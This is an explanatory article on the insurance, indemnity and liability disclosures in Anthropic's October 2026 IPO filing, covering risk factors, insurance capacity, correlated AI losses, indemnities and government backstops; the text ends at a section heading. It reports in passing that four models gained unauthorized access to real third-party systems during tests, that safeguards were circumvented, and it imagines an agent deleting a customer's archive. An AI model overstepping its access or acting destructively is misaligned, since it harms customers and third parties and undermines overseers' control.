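# Insurance and liability disclosures in Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing

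## The filing and the insurance terms needed to read it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. On 26 October 2026 it filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic had to tell investors what could go wrong, including events that would leave it owing money to customers, copyright holders, shareholders or people harmed by an AI system. It warned that its insurance might not cover such losses, and that the losses from a large enough catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could pay.

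### The registration statement

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them under the Securities Act of 1933, usually on Form S-1. The main part of an S-1 is the prospectus given to investors, which describes the business, its accounts, its management, the terms of the sale and the risks. SEC staff review the S-1 and may send comments, but the agency does not endorse the investment. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities" or ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus. The company and the others who stand behind the document remain responsible for its accuracy, and Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets buyers sue over material misstatements or omissions in it.

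On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which gave it the option to go public once the SEC finished its review. It filed publicly on 26 October, with the price and number of shares still blank and a warning on the cover that the preliminary prospectus was "not complete and may be changed".

Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts. This one updated the accounts, adding the third quarter, with revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic also added to the risk factors that it might "imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated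 progress due to AI. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 10 November. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) opened its roadshow, the round of presentations to prospective investors, with an expected price of $70 to $78 a share.

The SEC declared the S-1 effective on 18 November, which made it legal to sell the shares, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share that day. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold stock.

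Under Section 11, courts look at an S-1 as it stood when it became effective. Most news reports that reproduce the insurance passages date from 26 to 28 October, so they quote the first public version. Anthropic revised its risk factors at least once after that, so those quotations may differ from the effective text.

### Why companies list risks, and why the lists are long

A risk factor is a passage in the prospectus describing something that could make the investment lose value. Corporate Compliance Insights traces the requirement back to 1964, when the SEC advised sellers of "speculative" securities to summarize the main dangers in short paragraphs. In 1982 the SEC turned that advice into a rule for all offerings, and in 2005 it extended the rule to the annual and quarterly reports of listed companies. The rule is now Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements,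 and it requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. Information is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would think it important.

Item 105 also requires a company to explain concisely how each risk affects it (*17 CFR 229.105(b)*). If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front. According to the National Law Review, when the SEC amended the rule in 2020, it expected that companies would drop generic warnings and that the sections might get shorter.

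Anthropic's risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, a little over a quarter, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which is both an AI competitor and a customer of Anthropic, had used 38 pages out of more than 250 for its own. Anthropic's section also has the most words in a comparison of selected technology IPOs in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It has about 69,800 words, compared with about 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, the owner of Facebook.

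Length is weak evidence of danger, though, because lawyers have their own reasons to write at length. Shareholders may sue if a company leaves out a risk that later comes true, whereas including a risk that never comes true only adds a paragraph. Warnings can also help a company defend itself in court. Under a doctrine that American judges call "bespeaks caution", a company sued over an optimistic forecast can point to the specific warnings it printed alongside. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler tells its clients that well-drafted risk factors play an important role in that defence. A 1995 statute gives similar protection to forward-looking statements, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from it, so a company writing its first prospectus can rely only on the judge-made doctrine.

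Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* quotes the SEC's chairman calling risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". In February 2026 Atkins and a senior SEC official proposed rethinking them, perhaps with a standard list of baseline risks, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*. Investors have resisted proposals to give companies more protection from lawsuits. The New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC that "liability drives reliability", in a comment that appears in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*.

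The filing's wording shows the same caution. In its best-known sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI "could", without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic is reporting a concern, and it makes the danger depend on missing safeguards and gives no probability. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) rightly points out that the sentence describes a possible outcome, not an event.

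Other passages do describe past events. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which concedes that some circumvention has already happened. Mills found another such passage, which disclosed that four of the company's models had gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. These sentences are better evidence of what Anthropic has conceded than the conditional ones, however dramatic the conditional ones sound.

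Readers have disagreed about the filing's tone. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that existential risk comes up only briefly, and described S-1s in general as "mostly repetitious boilerplate" with a few parts that still matter.

For insurers and people with claims against the company, a handful of passages count. Writing for the insurance trade the day after the filing, Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, picked out these:

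- a warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity;
- indemnities, which are contractual promises to bear other parties' losses, with no maximum amount;
- a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for;
- a civil investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, which is a compulsory request for information and not a finding of wrongdoing;
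- the rising cost of directors-and-officers (D&O) insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders and some claims against the company itself.

The settlement and the FTC demand had already happened when Anthropic filed. The catastrophe had not, and may never.

### Who pays a liability claim

Liability insurance pays for harm the policyholder does to others. Suppose a fictional software company, Northgate, buys this insurance and agrees to pay the first $5 million of any claim itself. That amount is its retention, which works like the deductible on a car policy. No single insurer wants to cover all the rest, so Northgate's broker assembles a tower, a stack of policies from several insurers in which each pays only after the layer below is used up. The first insurer covers the next $10 million, the second the $15 million above that, and the third the $25 million above that. These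 three amounts are the policies' limits, the most each will pay, and they total $50 million.

The table shows how much each party pays, in millions of dollars, in three cases. In the third case, the claim falls under an exclusion, which is policy wording that removes a type of loss from cover.

| | Claim of 40 | Claim of 80 | Claim of 40, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate's retention | 5 | 5 | not applicable |
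| First insurer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second insurer | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Third insurer | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Northgate, for what remains | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Northgate's total cost | 5 | 30 | 40 |

Doubling the claim from $40 million to $80 million multiplies Northgate's own cost by six, because the larger claim exhausts the tower. The exclusion costs Northgate even more, although the claim is only $40 million. The total limit alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a company is protected. The exclusions matter just as much, and prospectuses seldom print them. Some policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses, so they may cover them without the insurer having intended it. The insurance industry calls this silent AI.

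Insurers also buy insurance, which is called reinsurance. If the third insurer has passed $15 million of its layer to a reinsurer, it still owes Northgate the full $25 million and then recovers $15 million from the reinsurer. Northgate is not a party to the reinsurance contract and will usually not notice it. But reinsurance affects how much cover is on sale, because an insurer that can pass on part of a risk can write larger policies.

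Capacity is the largest loss that an insurer, or the market as a whole, is able and willing to cover for a given risk. It depends heavily on whether claims arrive separately or together. Suppose the third insurer has sold the same $25 million layer to 40 companies. In an ordinary year, perhaps one of them has a claim large enough to reach that layer. But if all 40 have built their products on one AI model, and a fault in that model harms customers of every company in the same week, the insurer owes $1 billion. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for this build-up of claims from a shared cause. Reinsurers can reduce the effect by spreading the loss over more balance sheets, but they have taken on parts of the risk from many insurers, so the same event may bring them claims from several of those insurers.

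A company must use its own assets to pay any part of a claim that its insurers do not cover. Anthropic told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Mowshowitz put its funds at $131 billion in late October, before the share sale brought in more. Rijo reports about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and spread over some two decades, so a person with a large claim would be waiting for payment alongside other creditors. If a company's assets run out, its shareholders can lose what they invested but do not ordinarily owe anything further. The people who were harmed bear the remaining loss unless a government covers it.

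### Insurance and indemnity

Both insurance and an indemnity are promises to bear someone else's loss. An insurer makes that promise as a business, charging a premium and setting a limit, and insurance regulation requires it to hold money in reserve to pay claims. An indemnity is a clause in some other contract, such as a software licence, and the company that gives it need not be an insurer or set anything aside. Insurance reduces the losses Anthropic bears, while the indemnities it gives to customers add to them.

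Suppose Northgate agrees to indemnify a publisher that uses its software, without a cap, against third-party lawsuits over what the software produces. A court then orders the publisher to pay $60 million. Northgate owes the publisher the full amount and turns to its own insurers. Many liability policies exclude obligations that the policyholder took on only by contract. If Northgate's policies have this exclusion, it pays the whole $60 million. Otherwise, the tower pays $50 million and Northgate pays $10 million, made up of its $5 million retention and the $5 million above the tower's limit. If the contract had capped the indemnity at $10 million, the publisher would have had to bear the other $50 million.

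## The warning that a catastrophe could exceed insurance capacity

### What Anthropic wrote

Anthropic warned investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". It added that, given the scale of harm a catastrophic incident could cause, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate, may have" enough capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said insurers may also lack the expertise.

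The clause about the insurance industry as a whole is the unusual one, and Anthropic hedged it with both "potentially" and "may". The others are ordinary. Almost any company could write that its cover may prove insufficient, because every liability policy has a limit, and any company that needs layered policies from several insurers could write the clause about a single insurer.

The quoted passage also includes no dollar figure or probability for the potential loss. Insurers' money is finite, so a large enough loss would exceed insurance capacity in any industry. The warning is informative only if losses of that size are a realistic prospect.

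An insurer with the financial capacity to cover a risk may still decline it for lack of expertise, because its underwriters (the staff who decide which risks to accept, and at what price) cannot estimate how often losses will occur. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks people overstate the problem of missing data. Trout argues that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that AI systems are easier to study than early nuclear plants were because testers can deliberately attack a live model and record how it fails. Trout is more worried about the pace of change, which can make past losses a poor guide to future ones.

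Trout's best example of insurers estimating an uncertain risk well comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. This is a single favourable case, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, and so has an interest in the view that insurers can learn to price it.

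Some press coverage stated the risk more firmly than the filing did. In the headline of Sellers's 27 October article, the filing "admits" that a worst-case disaster could be too big for insurers, and Moneywise used the same verb in its summary of Zeballos-Roig's article. Both kept the conditional "could" or "may", but "admits" suggests an established fact that the company would have preferred to hide, rather than a possibility that the law required it to disclose. The summary line of a second article, Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, describes Anthropic's potential risks as "bigger than the insurance industry itself", with no "may" or "potentially", which Anthropic did not claim.

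Anthropic warned in the filing that its most capable models could help malicious actors pursue dangerous weapons. It listed "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" as possible misuses, noted that attackers had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and said that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. Nolan also quotes the filing as saying that misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers intended, could lead autonomous systems to "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

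The defendants would depend on the type of harm. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid, the victims may sue the criminal, the grid's operator and the developer, and a court must divide the blame among them. If a model does the damage without anyone's instruction, the developer and the customer that deployed it are the obvious defendants. Anthropic also expects a severe incident to bring regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, and liability insurance pays for little of either.

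These quotations come from the 26 October version, so the effective text may differ. Anthropic filed two amendments in early November and a third, *S-1/A-3*, on 17 November. The main changes that Rijo reports in the first amendment do not concern insurance.

### Where capacity comes from

An insurer's capacity depends first on its capital, the assets left after it sets aside money for the claims it expects. Premiums should cover claims in an ordinary year, and capital covers claims that exceed expectations, so an insurer needs more capital when its losses are volatile.

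A prudent insurer sets a maximum line, the most that an underwriter may commit to a single risk, so that one policyholder's losses can't use up all its capital. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of capital and a maximum line of 1 percent, or $100 million. If a reinsurer agrees to take 60 percent of each policy, the insurer can sell a $250 million policy and keep only $100 million of the risk. The other $150 million counts against the reinsurer's maximum line.

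The market's capacity for one risk is the total that insurers will commit to it, which is far smaller than their combined capital. Twenty insurers like the one above have $200 billion of capital between them but would provide at most $5 billion of cover to one policyholder.

American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability but not life or health, held a little over $1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024. Reinsurers worldwide held roughly $700 billion. The two figures partly overlap, and the same capital must also cover claims on houses, cars, factories and everything else these companies insure. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest single event for insurers, cost them about $100 billion at recent prices. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, according to Trout. The industry as a whole survived that loss, but insurers then cut back or stopped selling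 terrorism cover.

Whether an AI catastrophe could exceed the insurance industry's capital depends on the size of the loss, and Trout gives three past disasters for scale. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, cost tens of billions. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion. Insurers have enough capital to pay for a loss the size of NotPetya many times over, but a loss the size of the pandemic would be about fifteen times the capital of all American property and casualty insurers.

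But those figures are total economic losses, and a liability policy pays only for the part that a court or settlement assigns to the policyholder. Anthropic's warning that losses could exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry is therefore believable for a pandemic that victims could trace to a model, but hard to believe for a bad software failure, unless "capacity" also depends on how much insurers are willing to pay, as well as how much they could.

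### What AI developers have been able to buy

The cover that developers are known to hold is a tiny fraction of these totals. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, published by the Financial Times in October 2025, reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. All the newspaper's sources on the policy agreed that it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said of the insurance sector that "we don't yet have enough capacity" for AI model providers.

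No comparable figure for Anthropic's policies appears to be public. Summarizing the same report, Semafor compared the shortage to the early years of cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers lost heavily on a risk with no history, then raised premiums and narrowed coverage.

Newer evidence also suggests a shortage of cover but includes no dollar amounts. In January 2026 Trout wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic still could not buy enough. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that, by April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The shortage is worst for extreme losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so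 far, and treats catastrophic risks separately.

A company that cannot buy enough insurance can self-insure, which means setting aside its own money for claims. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had considered doing this. A more formal method is to set up a captive, an insurance company owned by its policyholder. Google and Microsoft already have captives for other purposes, and Trout expects major AI companies to set them up if insurers exclude catastrophic AI risk. A captive keeps money apart for claims and can buy reinsurance directly, but it brings in no outside money until it does. If Northgate, the fictional software company, puts $200 million of its own money into a captive, the total available to pay victims does not grow.

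### Why a shared cause defeats pooling

Kalinich also said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Pooling works when losses are independent, because in a large group the few policyholders who have losses are offset by the many who don't. Correlation between losses limits how far pooling can reduce risk, and a short formula gives that limit.

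Suppose an insurer sells n policies. The yearly loss on each has the same standard deviation s, a measure of how far losses typically stray from their expected value. Every pair of losses has the same correlation r, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in lockstep. The variance of the total loss (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of n individual variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to rs². Dividing this sum by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

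variance of the average loss = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the insurer sells more policies, the fraction containing n shrinks towards zero, but the r outside it does not change. For 1,000 uncorrelated policies, the variance is s²/1,000 and the standard deviation is about 0.03s. If r is 0.2, the variance is 0.2008s² and the standard deviation is about 0.45s, about fourteen times as large. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss, as a multiple of s, for other cases.

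| Number of policies | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.330 | 0.529 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.456 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.105 | 0.448 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.447 |

If losses on different policies have a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 policies to a million barely reduces the risk per policy. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a few years of claims data, more than triples the standard deviation of total losses for a group of 1,000 policies, compared with uncorrelated losses.

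The effect on capital is just as large. If s is $5 million, the total loss on 1,000 independent policies has a standard deviation of about $158 million. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about $2.24 billion. An insurer that wanted capital equal to two standard deviations would need about $316 million for the independent policies and about $4.5 billion for the correlated ones, although the number of policies and expected claims are the same. It would have to charge customers for holding the extra capital or sell fewer policies.

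An insurer that uses the standard deviation of claims to set its capital can still be unprepared for the worst year. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1 percent chance of a claim in any given year, and a fifth of that chance comes from a fault in an AI model they all use, which occurs on average once in 500 years. The correlation between any two firms is then about 0.2. Around eight firms claim in an ordinary year, but all 1,000 claim in the year of the fault. The standard deviation is about 44 claims, so an insurer with enough capital for three standard deviations above the average could cover only about 140 of those 1,000 claims. It could also collect premiums for decades without seeing any sign of the problem.

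A single event can affect every company that uses a particular AI model at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists an update that makes a model give false answers to one class of questions, a security hole in the system that runs the model, and a regulator's order to withdraw it. The paper contrasts such events with hurricanes, which reinsurance contracts can identify by name and whose severity depends on something measurable. A fault in a model has no such outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

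Buying from several software vendors does not remove the correlation if the vendors all build on the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about the AI that insurers use to estimate risk, but it applies equally to the companies they insure. The paper also gives a reason why r should stay below 1. Firms adapt a shared model differently and have different amounts at stake, so the same error can cost one firm a great deal and another nothing.

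*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges that accumulation risk from AI, the risk of many policyholders suffering related losses at once, is currently low or manageable through exclusions, because most uses are narrow and the market is young. It expects this to change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers and give AI systems more important work. When an exclusion applies, the policyholder bears the loss.

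### How much of a very large loss victims would recover

In a hypothetical case, courts hold one AI developer wholly liable for a $500 billion loss. The developer has $1 billion of insurance, and its suppliers claim another $200 billion because it can no longer honour its computing contracts. These three amounts are invented. The developer's own funds match Anthropic's, at about $223 billion. That is the $131 billion Mowshowitz counted in late October plus the $91.6 billion from the share sale, ignoring whatever Anthropic has spent since.

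The insurers pay their $1 billion, which leaves $499 billion unpaid. If the victims and the suppliers rank equally, as creditors without collateral usually do in an American bankruptcy, they divide the $223 billion in proportion to their claims, and about 71 percent goes to the victims.

| Source of payment | Victims receive ($bn) | Still unpaid ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 1 | 499 |
| Developer's own funds, shared with suppliers | 159 | 340 |

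The victims never recover about $340 billion, or 68 percent, of their loss. If no suppliers had made claims, the shortfall would be $276 billion. A real developer might raise more by selling its business or new shares, though probably at a low price after such an event. But it might have spent much of its cash on computing by the time the courts ruled. Some victims would have their own health, property or life insurance.

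In this example, insurance pays 0.2 percent of the loss. It would pay a fifth of a $5 billion claim, and the developer could easily afford the rest, so every victim would be paid in full. A shortage of insurance therefore costs a rich developer's shareholders first, and victims are underpaid only once the claims exceed everything the developer owns.

### The incentive to take too little care

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. This can also affect behaviour before any accident because, as the legal economist Steven Shavell argued, a party that cannot pay in full will disregard any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this argument to young companies that sell AI legal advice.

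Suppose the developer above has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing the $500 billion loss, and could halve that chance by spending $150 million a year. The spending would prevent an expected $250 million of harm a year, so society would gain from it. But the developer cannot lose more than its $223 billion, so its own expected saving is only about $112 million a year. If it considers only its own liability, it will not spend the money.

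Trout thinks other pressures push in the same direction. Developers are competing for a very large market, and they benefit from one another's safety research without paying for it. The company most willing to race ahead probably also underestimates the danger most. Trout thinks insurers would correct some of this, because the law requires them to hold capital against rare losses and they would charge riskier developers more.

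The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff disagree, arguing that liability insurers are unlikely to price cover for AI safety risks in a way that encourages companies to reduce them. Insurance can even make policyholders less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, an effect called moral hazard. Trout accepts part of this criticism and adds an example from cyber insurance. After some breaches, insurers provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may have reduced the insurers' payments, but it made the next breach harder to prevent.

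The size of the available policies is a more basic obstacle for a developer like Anthropic. A law requiring a start-up with $5 million to carry $100 million of liability insurance would put twenty times as much money at stake, giving the insurer a reason to watch the start-up closely. The same requirement would barely increase the amount at stake for a company with $223 billion. To cover damages beyond that company's own assets, insurers would have to provide hundreds of billions of dollars in cover, and Anthropic warns that this capacity may not exist.

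Shavell's argument also has exceptions. A company that expects an accident to bankrupt it may spend more on precautions than the simple calculation predicts, because part of the cost falls on creditors, who would otherwise receive that money in the bankruptcy. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* raises the opposite concern about liability in general, that the threat of lawsuits can make companies too cautious when a technology is new and its effects are uncertain.

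Courts cannot collect enough after a catastrophe, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a remedy that does not require insurance: courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases with causes similar to those of a possible catastrophe. Developers would then pay for the risk in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the Constitution's Due Process Clause. It also says juries probably could not estimate the link between a small harm and a possible catastrophe well enough for developers to respond to it. The paper instead proposes making the government the insurer of last resort.

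### The nuclear precedent

The American government has stepped in twice where private insurance was insufficient. In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build nuclear power plants could not buy enough cover for a severe accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the act's central bargain as a cap on liability for radiological damage, set at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

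The cover now comes in two layers. The operator of each large reactor site buys $500 million of insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together the layers come to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing above that amount, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

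The second layer gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. Trout credits insurers, who inspect plants and rate their safety, with part of the large fall in serious incidents since the industry's early years, though public regulation also became stricter over that period. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes applying the model to AI. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophic incidents, up to a cap and without proof of negligence, and would have to carry insurance for that liability.

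The comparison is weakest on pooling. The operators of more than 90 reactors contribute to the second layer, and if one reactor has an accident, most of the other operators can still pay. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. They use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's model might also appear in its rivals' models, and a catastrophe could reduce the value of all these companies when their contributions were due.

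Nuclear accidents are also easier to identify, because they happen at a licensed site and release measurable radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what would count as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes. *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear compared with those of nuclear catastrophes.

Victims would still bear the losses above a cap. Sixteen billion dollars would pay for about 3 percent of the hypothetical $500 billion loss, and the cap would prevent victims from claiming the developer's remaining assets. With a company as rich as Anthropic, victims would recover far less under a copy of the nuclear scheme at its present size than under ordinary liability.

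### The terrorism backstop

Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers generally covered terrorism without charging for it separately. Afterward, they restricted or withdrew this coverage. Banks often require such insurance before they lend, and Trout writes that major construction projects and commercial aviation came to a halt. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage to businesses and commits the federal government to sharing the largest losses.

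Under the Act's 2019 extension, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the affected types of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the remaining loss. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of terrorism claims would pay the $200 million deductible and $100 million of the rest, and the government would pay the other $400 million. The scheme applies only if the industry's losses exceed $200 million, and it stops at $100 billion a year.

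Trout fears that AI could follow the same course. Insurers are now exposed to AI catastrophes they have not priced, and after a first large loss they might exclude the risk all at once, leaving businesses unable to borrow or operate. A federal backstop could keep insurers selling cover. But it reimburses insurers for claims under policies they have sold, so it would not help a business whose policy excludes AI unless Congress also required insurers to offer the cover.

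An AI developer also has more control over its risks than a building owner has over terrorism. The owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack it, so cheap public support for its insurance does not make an attack much more likely. An AI developer decides how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it. If the government took on the developer's largest losses without charging for the risk or imposing conditions, the developer would have less reason to be careful.

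The federal government requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and this part of the terrorism scheme would be easier to apply to AI. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would commit no public money to claims, and it could supply the dollar figures missing from Anthropic's warning.

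The leading AI companies could also insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes. The members would enforce common standards and review one another's incidents, and they would have a strong reason to take the reviews seriously because their own money would be at risk. Like a captive, however, a mutual draws its funds from the companies it insures. It could spread one developer's loss across its rivals, but it could not pay out more than its members and any reinsurers put in.

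The main argument for making a national government the payer of last resort is that it can raise far more money than any of these companies. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* concedes that governments could not cover the damages from an existential catastrophe either, so only prevention helps against such risks.

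## Uncapped indemnities to customers and the copyright settlement

A clause in an ordinary sales contract can also leave a company owing more than its insurance pays. Sellers reports "uncapped indemnities" from Anthropic's filing, though these may cover only some customers or some kinds of claim. The best public guide to their scope is Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for businesses that use Claude. Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate different terms, and those contracts are mostly private.

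### What Anthropic promises its customers

The indemnity in the standard terms applies only when a third party claims that a customer's paid use of Claude, or something Claude produced, violates an intellectual property right. Anthropic must then defend the customer and pay for the lawyers, even if the claim turns out to be baseless. It must also pay any judgment the third party wins, and any settlement if Anthropic has approved it.

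The indemnity also covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train its models. If an author sues a bank for using an Anthropic model trained on pirated books, Anthropic must defend the bank.

Anthropic controls the defence, including the choice of lawyers and the decision to settle. The customer can refuse a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing obligation. A customer that reports a claim late or fails to cooperate can lose its protection if this seriously harms the defence.

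Several exclusions leave some risks with the customer. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's inputs, from changes the customer made to the output, or from use that the customer knew or should have known was infringing. A company that asks Claude for a story about a famous cartoon character and then sells it would probably have to pay for any infringement claim itself. Anthropic also excludes claims over patented inventions that appear in an output, which matters to software firms because Claude might write code that uses a patented method.

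The broadest exclusion applies to combining Claude or its output with technology or content from elsewhere, which nearly every business does when it connects Claude to its own software and documents. The words "to the extent" limit the exclusion to the part of a claim that the combination caused, but a customer and Anthropic could easily disagree about how large that part is.

### How the liability cap works with the indemnity

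For most other claims under the contract, neither side owes more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Neither owes anything for lost profits, lost data or other indirect losses. A separate clause lifts these limits for indemnities.

Suppose a publisher pays Anthropic $2 million a year. If a novelist wins $10 million from the publisher over text that Claude wrote, Anthropic pays the full amount unless an exclusion applies. If Claude, working on its own as an agent, deletes the publisher's archive and causes a $10 million loss, the publisher can recover at most $2 million. It may recover nothing, because the terms exclude lost data.

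| Event | Who pays under the standard terms |
|---|---|
| An author sues a customer because Anthropic trained Claude on pirated books | Anthropic, without a cap |
| A customer pastes a rival's manual into Claude, and the rival sues over the result | The customer |
| A customer withdraws a product after a copyright ruling and loses sales | The customer |
| A Claude agent damages a customer's systems | Anthropic, up to 12 months' fees, and the customer for the rest |
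| A customer breaks Anthropic's usage policy, and a victim sues Anthropic | The customer, without a cap |

The last row comes from a second indemnity, which customers give to Anthropic. It is also uncapped, but it is worth little if the customer is a small company.

Anthropic warned that its contractual caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over rogue AI agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes a September version of the prospectus, in which Anthropic said that customers and users could bring such claims and that the legal framework was uncertain. It is also unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when they legally bind the business that deployed it.

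The doubt is reasonable because a cap binds only the parties to the contract, so a stranger whose bank account an agent emptied could sue Anthropic for the whole loss. Even between the parties, California law, which governs most of these contracts, does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. Losses from agents could therefore become large even without an indemnity.

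### Why Anthropic offers the indemnity

Anthropic announced the indemnity in late 2023. The announcement, reproduced in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*, gave a start date of 1 January 2024 for businesses that connect their software directly to Claude. Businesses using Claude through Amazon's cloud service were to be covered shortly afterwards.

Competitors had offered similar protection first. The law firm Proskauer noted at the time that Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google were offering it, each with its own exceptions and generally not to users of free versions. Microsoft's protection applied only if customers used the safety filters built into its products. Google gave two indemnities, one for its training data and one for its models' output. Anthropic's 2023 wording listed patents, trade secrets, trademarks and copyrights, and its current terms refer to any intellectual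 property right.

Software companies commonly exempt intellectual property indemnities from their liability caps, as Anthropic does, but many more owners could sue over a large language model. A dispute over conventional software usually concerns a few patents or some copied code, while a model's training data may include millions of works whose owners never agreed to their use.

### One ruling and many customers

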